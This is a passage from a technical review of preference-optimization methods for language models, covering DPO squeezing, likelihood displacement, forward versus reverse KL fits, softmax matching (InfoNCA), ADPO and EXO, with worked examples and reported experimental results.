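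In a language model, the push away from the rejected answer can act alone, because the model applies a softmax at every token. The chosen and rejected answers share a context only up to the first token at which they differ. After that, every token of the rejected answer follows text that the chosen answer doesn't contain, so nothing offsets the push away in those contexts, as in the second row of the table. Shared weights then carry the effect to other contexts. Ren and Sutherland represent this with a term that measures how strongly an update on one text changes the predictions on another. They acknowledge that the two pushes interact in more complicated ways in a real model than in their single-softmax result, and leave a detailed analysis to future work.

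Their experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, which are small by current standards. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. None of these became more probable during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answers. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO, whereas supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves from −130 to −90.

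This is good evidence that the next-token distributions became sharper, but weaker evidence that the model settled on a few complete answers. The measurement takes the most likely token at each position given the preceding text of the chosen answer, so those tokens together may not form an answer the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

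They also tested the mechanism directly. If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making rejected answers more likely before DPO should weaken it. They fine-tuned one model on both the chosen and rejected answers and a baseline on only the chosen answers, then ran the same DPO training on each. As predicted, in the model fine-tuned on both, the other tracked responses lost probability more slowly and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with the baseline according to both ChatGPT and Claude 3. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3.

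Later papers find squeezing outside DPO too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates the one-step theory and applies it to negative gradients in general, including those in machine unlearning and in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to a prompt relative to one another. *SPS* (2026) reports that GRPO training sharpens the output distribution through squeezing and reduces diversity. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces a similar redistribution in multiclass logistic regression. It argues that lowering the probability of rejected responses is harmful only once they are extremely unlikely, when lowering it further teaches the model little, and proposes weakening the gradient there. Squeezing therefore requires only a softmax and training that lowers the probability of an already unlikely option, and it can occur under objectives with either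 direction of KL.

### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing describes where probability goes, and related work examines why the chosen response loses it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss decreases. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

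Researchers had previously blamed limited model capacity, long responses, or conflicts among many training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

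| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

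Some of these drops in probability are harmless, since probability only moved from "Yes" to "yes". But when the two answers had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often had the opposite meaning.

Squeezing as described above can't explain these results. Both answers are single tokens in the same context, so the terms proportional to π(y) cancel. Razin and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A language model computes a vector h from the context, called the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of h with that token's own vector, its unembedding. The scores all depend on h, so they are not independent. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose unembedding has a positive component in that direction.

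A small invented example shows how training on "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes". Let the unembeddings be (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", and let h start at (−1, 2). The scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The DPO direction is (−1, 1) − (−2, 0) = (1, 1). A step of that size takes h to (0, 3), where "No" and "Yes" each have probability 0.49 and "Never" has 0.02. A second step takes h to (1, 4), where "Yes" has 0.88. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows at each step, but the score of "No" stays at 3 because its unembedding is perpendicular to the direction of movement. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels when one unembedding is subtracted from the other.

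For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all token positions in the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖², and a higher value means more similar answers and a greater risk of displacement. The derivation assumes that the hidden embeddings can be adjusted freely, which is not true in a real network. In experiments, the score still identified the examples that contributed most to displacement in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, while other similarity measures did not.

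When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the examples with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised term to the loss. Noise-contrastive alignment, which a later section describes, uses its loss to counter the fall in the probability of chosen responses.

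Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement on the single-token task when they replaced DPO with IPO, so bounding the margin does not prevent it. Displacement alone is not evidence of concentration, because the probability lost by the chosen responses could spread over many others.

### Are contrastive losses mode-seeking?

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, appear to contradict the forward-KL theorem. They classify DPO and reinforcement learning as mode-seeking and supervised methods as mode-covering, and they support this classification with three lemmas.

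Lemma 6.1 covers methods that train on fresh samples from the current policy. For reinforcement learning, it restates that maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to the target. The lemma also includes methods that imitate the policy's own samples using reward-based weights, but the claim that these optimize J is stated without proof. A single on-policy step with weights e^(r/β) increases the average of e^(r/β), a different objective that also favors high-reward answers.

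Lemma 6.3 applies to supervised training on a fixed set of responses sampled from the reference policy, each with a nonnegative weight F. Maximizing the weighted log-likelihood minimizes a forward KL whose target is proportional to π_ref·F. This target is π* if F = e^(r/β), but other weights, such as a filter that keeps only high-scoring answers, give different targets.

Tajwar and colleagues accept that contrastive methods do not minimize a reverse KL, but they claim that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the responses that are currently most likely. Lemma 6.2, their lemma about DPO, establishes something weaker. It states that for any model there is some dataset on which log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) grows at least as much when the update also pushes down the rejected response (the negative gradient) as when it only pushes up the chosen one.

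The proof rests on an average. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Adding a negative gradient of strength c₂ changes the growth of the log-odds in proportion to

c₂·( ‖g_l‖² − g_l·g_w ).

(The paper prints another coefficient, c₁, on the first term, apparently by mistake.) If y_l is sampled from the policy, g_l and g_l·g_w both average to zero, while ‖g_l‖² has a positive average. At least one possible y_l must therefore make the bracket positive. The argument doesn't guarantee that the preference dataset contains such a response, and the lemma doesn't involve the most likely response.

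With a separate score for each response, the bracket equals 1 + π(y_w) − π(y_l), which is positive for practically every pair. The lemma's inequality therefore holds even when the most likely response is losing probability, so a faster-growing margin is not evidence of mode-seeking. In the table of steps, for example, the negative gradient makes the log-odds grow by 2.00 instead of 0.85, yet the probability of y₁ still falls from 0.60 to 0.44.

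Under the second half of the lemma, the chosen response also gains more with the negative gradient than without it if g_w·g_l is zero or negative. For y₂ and y₃ the product is 0.085, so the condition fails, and y₂ ends at 0.497 with the negative gradient and 0.531 without it.

The table does support a comparative version of the claim, that the negative gradient keeps more probability on the model's current most likely answer than supervised training would. After the combined step, y₁ has probability 0.44, compared with 0.33 after imitating y₂ alone. This only partly resembles reverse KL. Minimizing reverse KL concentrates the policy on peaks of the target, which depend on the reward, whereas squeezing favors peaks of the current policy, whatever their reward. If y₁ were a bad answer, a reverse-KL update would lower its probability, but squeezing would raise it.

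Tajwar and colleagues also analyze single steps on the true forward and reverse KL. They show that, under certain conditions, a reverse-KL step favors whichever of two equally good responses is already more likely, even when the policy could represent the target exactly. This result is relevant to reinforcement learning, but it applies to DPO only to the extent that a DPO update resembles a reverse-KL update.

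### When each account applies

The two accounts agree about a loss that compares many responses from the reference, gives each a soft label and uses β_π = 1. In the limit of many responses, its gradient is that of likelihood training weighted by e^(r/β), which Lemma 6.3 calls mode-covering. The soft labels also keep the solution finite, because when every candidate's reward share is above zero, the loss grows without limit as any candidate's score falls toward minus infinity relative to the others. *ADPO* notes that its loss of this kind is strictly convex in the candidates' scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, so the best scores are unique up to that constant. When the policy can't match the target, it is reasonable to expect mass-covering here, provided that the candidates include the good answers.

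When each pair has only one label, the direction of the label divergence has little effect on how varied the policy's answers are. If the network can separate every chosen answer from its rejected partner, the loss can approach zero but never reach it, and many different policies can bring it close, including some that keep all the good answers and some that keep only one. Which policy training produces depends on how likely the rejected answers were at the start, how similarly the network represents the two answers in each pair, and when training stops. For example, Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers with a small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm but raised it with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where the two answers in a pair tended to differ more.

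Squeezing happens during training, while a KL divergence describes the endpoint, so a loss with a finite, mass-covering minimum can still concentrate the policy on the way there. If that minimum matches the target, the pushes balance there and squeezing stops. Developers usually stop training before reaching such a minimum, so even a model trained with soft labels could end up more peaked than its target.

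The available measurements do not establish which effect dominates in practice. In the density plot for GPT-2 large, DPO gave too much weight to continuations that the reference model rarely produces, which is more consistent with a mass-covering fit than with squeezing. Ren and Sutherland instead found that DPO tended to shift probability toward the tokens that were already most likely under the model. The models, data and quantities measured all differed, so neither result refutes the other. No one seems to have run a direct test yet. Such a test would start from one reference model and a set of prompts with several known good answers, vary the number of candidates and labels per prompt, and record how much probability each good answer keeps during training.

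## What changes when many scored responses are compared at once?

A preference pair records only which of two responses was preferred. Some datasets contain several responses to each prompt, each with a numerical score from a person, a reward model or another language model. Softmax matching trains on all the scored responses to a prompt together.

### Softmax matching

Training uses the reward shares w_i introduced earlier as target weights and the policy shares p_i, computed from the log-ratios, as predicted weights. It minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ w_i log p_i. For example, suppose four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and β_r = 0.2. Dividing the rewards by β_r gives 5, 4, 2.5 and 1, and exponentiating gives 148.4, 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7. Dividing each of these by their sum, 217.9, gives the target weights.

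| Reward | Target weight | Predicted weight at the start | First push on log-probability | Best log-ratio, relative to the top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.681 | 0.25 | +0.431 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.251 | 0.25 | +0.001 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.25 | −0.194 | −2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.25 | −0.238 | −4 |

The last two columns assume β_π = 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the log-ratios are zero and each predicted weight is 1/4. The push on each response is w_i − p_i. The second response barely moves at first because its target weight is already close to 1/4. As the top response rises and the bottom two fall, the loss drops from 1.386 toward its minimum of 0.824, the entropy of the target weights. At that minimum, the difference between any two responses' log-ratios equals their reward gap divided by β_r·β_π.

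The reward temperature β_r controls how much weight the lower-scored responses get. At β_r = 1, the four weights are 0.35, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.16. At β_r = 0.05, the top response gets 0.98 and the second gets nearly all the rest.

### Identifying the response that came from the target

Chen and colleagues derive this loss from a classification task. Draw one response from the target π* and K − 1 from the reference, shuffle them, and try to identify the one from the target. If it is in position ν, the probability of the whole set is

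π*(y_ν) · Π_{i≠ν} π_ref(y_i) = [π*(y_ν)/π_ref(y_ν)] · Π_i π_ref(y_i).

The product on the right is the same for every ν. Since all positions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(ν | y₁, …, y_K) = [π*(y_ν)/π_ref(y_ν)] / Σ_j [π*(y_j)/π_ref(y_j)] = e^(r_ν/β) / Σ_j e^(r_j/β).

The last step uses π*/π_ref = e^(r/β)/Z. Z cancels, so the correct answer to the task is a softmax of the rewards. Replacing π* with π_θ gives the policy's answer, e^(ℓ_ν)/Σ_j e^(ℓ_j), and training fits this answer to the correct one by maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues call the method InfoNCA, after InfoNCE, a contrastive loss commonly used to learn representations of text and images.

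Since nobody can sample from π* directly, Chen and colleagues draw all K responses from the reference and weight each in proportion to π*/π_ref:

L_exact = −E Σ_i [e^(r_i/β)/(K·Z)] · log p_i.

Z is still unknown, so they estimate it by the average over the candidates, Ẑ = (1/K)·Σ_j e^(r_j/β). The bracket then becomes w_i, which gives the softmax matching loss. In practice, they let the two temperatures vary separately.

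InfoNCA has the same formula as L_K, the K-response DPO loss of Ji and colleagues, so the limit theorem for L_K applies to it under the same conditions. Ordinary DPO is the case with K = 2 and β_r tending to 0. The higher-rated response then gets all the target weight, and the loss becomes −log σ(β_π·ℓ_w − β_π·ℓ_l). The product β_r·β_π also tends to 0, so the best margin becomes infinite, as it is for any pair with a single hard label.

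### The bias from estimating the normalizer

Replacing Z by Ẑ changes how much each candidate set counts. The exact loss can be rewritten as

L_exact = E[ (Ẑ/Z) · (−Σ w_i log p_i) ],

so it gives more weight to sets with better responses, while the practical loss gives every set the same weight. A policy that can represent π* minimizes both, because it can make p equal w in every set. A more limited policy has to accept errors somewhere, and the two losses can lead it to accept different ones.

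The difference is large when good responses are rare. In the earlier example, a response has a reward advantage of 1 and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, with β = 0.1. With K = 4, the exact loss gives a set containing that response about 5,500 times the weight of a set without it. Sets containing it make up about 69% of the total weight in the exact loss and 0.04% in the practical one. A limited policy could therefore fit the practical loss well while ignoring the best response.

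Small sets also distort the target weights. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are good, with rewards 1 higher than the rest, and β_r = 0.2 and β_π = 1. Good responses then make up 94% of the target distribution, but many small sets contain no good responses.

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average target weight on good responses | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

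Softmax matching compensates for this distortion because its predicted weights come from the same small sets. Weighted imitation, which minimizes −Σ w_i log π_θ(y_i), does not compensate for it. With K = 4 and responses drawn once from the reference, its best policy would give good responses only 34% of the time.

### What scored sets lose when reduced to pairs

A common way to use scored sets with DPO is to keep the best response and one other, chosen at random. In the four-response example, the best response's log-ratio should exceed the others by 1, 2.5 and 4, but all three possible pairs get the same label because the best response wins each one. No pair compares the response scoring 0.8 with the one scoring 0.5, so the data contain no information about their order.

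Using all six pairs recovers the ranking of the four responses but not the differences between their scores. Giving each pair the soft label σ((r_i − r_j)/β_r) would recover the differences too, because each pairwise loss would then have its minimum at the same log-ratio gap as softmax matching. If the policy can fit all the gaps, reducing the data to pairs loses information only when it discards responses and scores.

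### The UltraFeedback experiment

Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various language models. GPT-4 rated each response from 0 to 10. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B and trained for one epoch, updating only a small set of added weights. The table also includes NCA, a companion loss that constrains each response's log-ratio separately. "Best against each" pairs the top response with each of the other three, and "all six pairs" sums the DPO loss over every pair.

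| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | – |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

In MT-bench, GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions out of 10, and in AlpacaEval a model judge compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Chen and colleagues chose GPT-4-based tests because GPT-4 also produced the training ratings, so these scores measure how well each method learned GPT-4's preferences. InfoNCA led on both tests, but in the human comparisons it did no better than the simple DPO variant that pairs the best response with each of the others.

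To isolate the effect of the number of responses, K, the experiments always included the top-rated response and varied how many others were added. As K increased from 2 to 3 to 4, InfoNCA's MT-bench score rose from 7.38 to 7.59 to 7.63, while its AlpacaEval score went from 90.7 to 90.2 to 92.4. NCA's MT-bench score rose from 7.32 to 7.33 to 7.52. The extra responses seem to help, but the gains are small and are reported without error bars.

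Chen and colleagues attribute InfoNCA's advantage to its use of all the information in the ratings, and to a guarantee of reaching the optimal policy that combined DPO pairs lack. But their default temperatures make it unlikely that soft weights were the cause. With β_r = 0.01, a response half a point below the best gets almost no weight. Even if the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best response would have about 148 times its weight. Except when top ratings tie or nearly tie, InfoNCA therefore reduces to

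log(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j)),

where m_j is the margin of the best response over response j. The DPO variant that pairs the best response with each of the others minimizes Σ_j log(1 + e^(−m_j)). Both losses use the same three comparisons and ignore the order of the losing responses. They differ in how they combine the comparisons: at the start of training, for example, the DPO variant pushes twice as hard. A sweep over both temperatures points the same way, since performance depended more on β_π than on β_r.

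The trained models were also far from any optimum the guarantee covers. With both temperatures at 0.01, a one-point rating gap requires a log-ratio gap of 10,000, or 1,000 after rescaling, and one epoch of training can't get close to either. The experiment therefore compares the early path of training under each loss.

Another of their tests supports using log-ratios. When they replaced the log-ratios in InfoNCA with plain log-probabilities, the MT-bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65 and the KL divergence from the supervised model rose from 0.47 to 4.39.

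### Anchored DPO and noisy labels

*ADPO* uses a groupwise loss with the same softmax form and calls the reference policy an anchor. The target weights can come from rewards, rankings, votes or a teacher model. *ADPO* argues that forward KL is preferable when labels are noisy, because reverse KL may concentrate probability on a candidate that a labeling error favored.

How well this argument holds depends on where the noise enters. Hard labels that match w on average, such as the recorded wins in DPO, do no harm because the cross-entropy is linear in the weights. Noise in the rewards doesn't average out, because it passes through the nonlinear softmax first. For example, with β_r = 0.2, a response whose reward is 0.2 higher than its rival's should get a weight of 0.73. If noise raises or lowers that gap by 0.4 with equal probability, the average weight is only 0.61. Zero-mean reward noise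 does average out in the reverse divergence KL(p ‖ w), which is linear in the rewards apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy. Forward KL therefore has the advantage when the votes are noisy, and reverse KL has it when the scores are noisy.

The main experiments in *ADPO* used synthetic data and small networks of 8,000 to 260,000 parameters, with no language model. Each network learned to rank four candidates in twelve settings, covering four kinds of noise or distribution shift, each at three levels of severity. *ADPO* measured the probability each network assigned to the truly best candidate, which would be 0.25 by chance. Listwise training, which compares all four candidates at once, did best in 11 of the 12 settings.

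The reported improvement of up to 93% over "standard DPO" is misleading because that baseline has no reference policy. The pairwise variant with hard labels, anchored to a reference policy, is closer to what Rafailov and colleagues call DPO. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, this variant scored 0.675, compared with 0.734 for listwise training and 0.418 for the baseline with hard labels. Across the twelve settings, listwise training beat the anchored variant by 0.02 to 0.06 in eleven and lost by 0.02 in one. The reference policy was trained briefly on clean data, which helped every anchored method, although the paper reports gains of 8–15% even with a random reference.

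The paper reports that hard labels beat soft ones in 7 of 12 settings, but in its results table the winner depends on the anchor. Soft labels won 9 of 12 comparisons with an anchor, and hard labels won 10 of 12 without one. Every method compared minimizes a forward KL, so the results can't show whether forward KL handles noise better than reverse KL.

### Fresh samples and verifiable rewards

Two papers from 2026 apply softmax matching to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. In each round, both sample K new answers from the current policy and set the target by tilting that policy, rather than a fixed reference, toward higher rewards. With exact updates and a constant temperature τ, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π₀·e^(t·r/τ), where π₀ is the starting policy. This is the reward-tilted target with β = τ/t, so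 it sharpens every round. As t grows, the policy approaches one that gives only the highest-scoring answers, in the same relative proportions as under π₀.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) standardizes the rewards within each group of K answers, multiplies their exponentials by the old policy's shares of those answers, and fits the new policy's shares to the resulting target by cross-entropy. In tests where small transformers had to produce a whole sequence correctly to earn any reward, error fell from 8.9% at K = 4 to 0.36% at K = 64, while GRPO's fell from 19.4% to 5.6%. Kaddour cautions that larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but that standardizing also makes their targets sharper. When one of the K answers succeeds, its standardized reward exceeds that of the failures by K/√(K−1), so starting from equal shares it gets 77% of the target weight at K = 4 and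 98% at K = 64.

Kaddour also trained two language models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using K = 16. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, his method and GRPO both ended at about 85–87% accuracy. On a graph-coloring task, the larger model reached a training score of about 0.96 with his method and stayed near zero with GRPO. His method did better on the task where successes were rare at first. He leaves larger models to future work.

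*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares both directions of KL on the same target weights. It proves that the usual group-based policy gradient equals the first step of a reverse-KL fit to a softmax target, and then fits that target explicitly. Across 15 comparisons in logic, mathematics, programming and geometry, the forward and reverse versions each beat the matching policy-gradient method 13 times on Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. On Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, the forward version beat the policy-gradient method in all 15 comparisons and the reverse version did so in 11. The forward version had a higher Pass@k than the reverse version in 13 of the 15.

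This is more direct evidence for mass-covering than the DPO comparisons, because the target weights are the same and only the direction of the fit differs. Qu and colleagues also prove that when the forward divergence is small, no candidate with substantial target weight can have a predicted weight near zero. That guarantee applies only to the K sampled answers, so neither direction can recover a correct answer that the policy no longer produces.

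They also tried weighted imitation, which keeps the target weights but replaces the policy's shares with plain log-probabilities. Performance dropped severely on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They attribute the drop to the loss of competition among the answers, which makes the updates noisier. Noise is a plausible cause because, apart from length normalization, the expected first step on fresh samples is the same with or without the shares. However, finite-K bias would also affect later steps on the same group.

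## How does efficient exact optimization target the reverse KL?

Reverse KL averages the mismatch over the policy's own responses, so the direct way to minimize it is to keep sampling from the policy during training, as reinforcement learning does. Efficient exact optimization (EXO), which Ji and colleagues propose as an alternative to DPO, estimates this divergence from responses that the reference policy generated beforehand. Like softmax matching, EXO compares the policy shares p_i and the reward shares w_i of K candidates, but it reverses the direction of the KL divergence between them.

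### Splitting β into two temperatures

Ji and colleagues first generalize the regularized reward J. They split β into β_r and β_π, whose product is β, and apply the objective to the tempered policy π̃_θ ∝ π_θ^(β_π)·π_ref^(1−β_π):

J̃(π_θ) = E[r(x,y)] − β_r·KL(π̃_θ ‖ π_ref), with responses drawn from π̃_θ.

By the same identity as before, maximizing J̃ is equivalent to minimizing KL(π̃_θ ‖ π*_r), where π*_r ∝ π_ref·e^(r/β_r). If the two distributions match, then π_θ^(β_π) ∝ π_ref^(β_π)·e^(r/β_r), and taking the β_π-th root gives π_θ ∝ π_ref·e^(r/β). Every split therefore has the same ideal policy, the reward-tilted target π*. Setting β_π = 1 recovers J.

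### From policy samples to reference samples

The derivation is again shortest for β_π = 1 and β_r = β. Since π_θ/π_ref = e^ℓ and π*/π_ref = e^(r/β)/Z, we can rewrite the reverse KL as an average over the reference policy:

KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = E_ref[ e^(ℓ(y)) · log( e^(ℓ(y)) / (e^(r(y)/β)/Z) ) ].

This is importance weighting, the same reweighting by π_θ/π_ref as in the forward derivation. The formula still contains Z, so EXO draws K responses from the reference and divides each exponential by its total over those K, a step known as self-normalization. The factor e^(ℓ_i) becomes the policy share p_i, the factor e^(r_i/β)/Z becomes the reward share w_i, and the loss is

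L_EXO = E Σ p_i log(p_i/w_i) = E KL(p ‖ w).

Theorem 3.2 in the paper shows that, in the limit of many candidates, the gradient of L_EXO equals the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which is −1/β times the gradient of J. As K grows, the averages of e^(ℓ_j) and e^(r_j/β) over the candidates approach 1 and Z, respectively. So p_i approaches e^(ℓ_i)/K, w_i approaches e^(r_i/β)/(K·Z), and the sum becomes a sample average of the importance-weighted expression above.

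"Exact" refers to this agreement between gradients, which holds throughout training and for any network, including one that cannot represent π*. DPO's derivation guarantees agreement with J only at the optimum. Even with EXO, a policy that cannot represent π* ends at a reverse-KL fit, which may leave out some modes of π*. When β_π ≠ 1, the limit is the gradient of J̃, which may point in a different direction from the gradient of J.

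### How the first step differs from softmax matching

EXO changes the log-probability of response k in proportion to p_k·(KL(p ‖ w) − log(p_k/w_k)). The four responses from the softmax matching example, with β_r = 0.2 and β_π = 1, show the difference at the start of training, when every policy share is 0.25.

| Reward | Target weight | First push, softmax matching | First push, EXO |
|---|---|---|---|
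| 1.0 | 0.681 | +0.431 | +0.469 |
| 0.8 | 0.251 | +0.001 | +0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | −0.194 | −0.156 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | −0.238 | −0.531 |

When the K responses have equal shares, EXO's push on response k is (r_k − average reward)/(K·β_r), which is an ordinary policy-gradient step. EXO raises the second-best response because its reward is above average, whereas softmax matching barely changes it. EXO also pushes the worst response down the most. At this point, EXO's supposedly mode-seeking loss spreads its upward push over more responses than the mass-covering loss of softmax matching does.

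The factor p_k changes this as training goes on. Once a response's policy share has fallen close to zero, the gradient barely raises it, as with the exact reverse-KL gradient, whereas softmax matching would still raise it at nearly full strength.

### How many candidates are enough?

With small candidate sets, EXO's minimum can be far from the true reverse-KL fit. For example, suppose the three responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and their probabilities depend on a single parameter. With all temperatures equal to 1 and candidates drawn from the uniform reference, the best fits are as follows.

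| Loss | Quantity | K = 2 | K = 4 | K → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax matching (forward) | Probability of B | 0.481 | 0.530 | 0.566 |
| | Expected reward | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| EXO (reverse) | Probability of B | 0.506 | 0.565 | 0.664 |
| | Expected reward | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.42 |

EXO with four candidates produces almost the same policy as the forward KL with infinitely many. The forward and reverse KL produce clearly different policies only in the limit of many candidates. In a larger space of responses, EXO could need many more candidates to approach that limit.

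Sampling candidates from the reference model also weakens EXO. Reverse KL strongly penalizes a bad response that the policy generates often, but EXO can penalize that response only if it appears among the candidates. If a bad response becomes common during training but the reference model almost never generates it, few candidate sets will contain it.

### Training on preference pairs

When only preference labels are available, Ji and colleagues set K = 2 and build the target shares from the label. A hard label would give the rejected response a share of zero and make the divergence infinite, so they use 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the rejected one, with ε = 0.001 in their experiments. Let u = β_π(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) be the margin and p = σ(u). The loss for a pair is

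p log(p/(1−ε)) + (1−p) log((1−p)/ε).

Because log(p/(1−p)) = u, its derivative with respect to the margin is

p(1−p)(u − L), where L = log((1−ε)/ε).

DPO with the same smoothed label has the loss −(1−ε) log p − ε log(1−p), whose derivative is p − (1−ε). Both derivatives are zero at u = L. The table shows them for ε = 0.01, which makes L about 4.6. A negative derivative means that training raises the margin.

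| Margin u | EXO | Label-smoothed DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.06 | −0.98 |
| −2 | −0.69 | −0.87 |
| 0 | −1.15 | −0.49 |
| 2 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| 5 | +0.003 | +0.003 |

All margins are zero at the start, so each loss pushes equally hard on every pair, and the first updates of the two losses differ only in size. Ji and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales its steps and so largely cancels a constant factor. The losses separate once the margins spread out, though they still behave much alike on pairs the policy ranks correctly. At a margin of 2, each derivative has fallen to between 22% and 24% of its starting value. On pairs the policy ranks wrongly, DPO pushes harder than at the start, and EXO pushes less. At a margin of −5, EXO's push is about a fifteenth of DPO's, so it barely corrects a badly misranked pair.

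Ignoring the misranked pair is sensible if its label is wrong, which it may be, since other pairs must have driven the margin to −5. But the pair may also be a rare exception to the general pattern, and EXO would be slow to learn it.

### When labelers disagree

The pairwise loss also distorts preferences that are not unanimous. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ with probability q, and each comparison in the dataset carries a single label. Let u now be the margin of y₁ over y₂. Labels in favor of y₁ contribute p(1−p)(u − L) to the derivative, and labels in favor of y₂ contribute p(1−p)(u + L). Their average is

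p(1−p)(u − (2q−1)L),

so the best margin is (2q−1)L. The Bradley-Terry model calls for log(q/(1−q)), which is where unsmoothed DPO has its minimum. At q = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, EXO's margin is 2.76, against the correct 1.39. The trained policy then implies that 94% of labelers prefer y₁, when only 80% do. With ε = 0.001 the margin is 4.14, which implies 98%. As ε shrinks further, the margin grows without limit for any q above one half, so EXO treats a narrow majority almost like a unanimous vote.

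The distortion arises because reverse KL averages the logarithms of the target shares, so the result depends on the values chosen for ε and 1 − ε. Forward KL is linear in the shares, so single labels average out correctly.

The resulting margins may also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The correct margins are 1 for each neighboring pair and 2 for the outer pair, so the outer margin equals the sum of the other two. With ε = 0.01, EXO's best margins are 2.12 for each neighboring pair and 3.50 for the outer pair. The two smaller margins add up to 4.25, not 3.50, so no policy can satisfy all three, even with unlimited capacity.

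This problem arises only when each pair has a single hard label. If several people label the same pair, a developer can replace 1 − ε with the average of their labels, 0.8, and the minimum moves back to 1.39. Scores from a reward model also avoid the problem because they give soft shares directly.

### The movie-review test

Ji and colleagues first compared the methods with GPT-2 large on the movie-review task they used for their density plot. They set β_π to 0.1, and also set β_r to 0.1 for the versions that learn from scored responses. They plotted each checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference, estimated from four completions for each of 512 test prompts. On this plot, a better method has a higher reward at the same divergence.

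EXO had the best curve of reward against KL from the reference policy, both when it learned from pairs and when it learned from a reward model. With scored responses, its curve began to settle as K rose from 4 to 8, which is consistent with the theorem. EXO also reached high rewards in fewer training steps than DPO or PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. But reward and KL are the two terms of J, so the test measures exactly what reverse KL optimizes. A forward fit could do worse on this test and still produce good and more varied text.

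The forward method in this comparison is K-response DPO, or softmax matching. It beat pairwise DPO at K = 4, but its curve got worse when K rose to 8. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign of the mean-seeking behavior of forward KL. That explanation is possible but not compelling, because a larger K improves the forward fit too in the three-response example.

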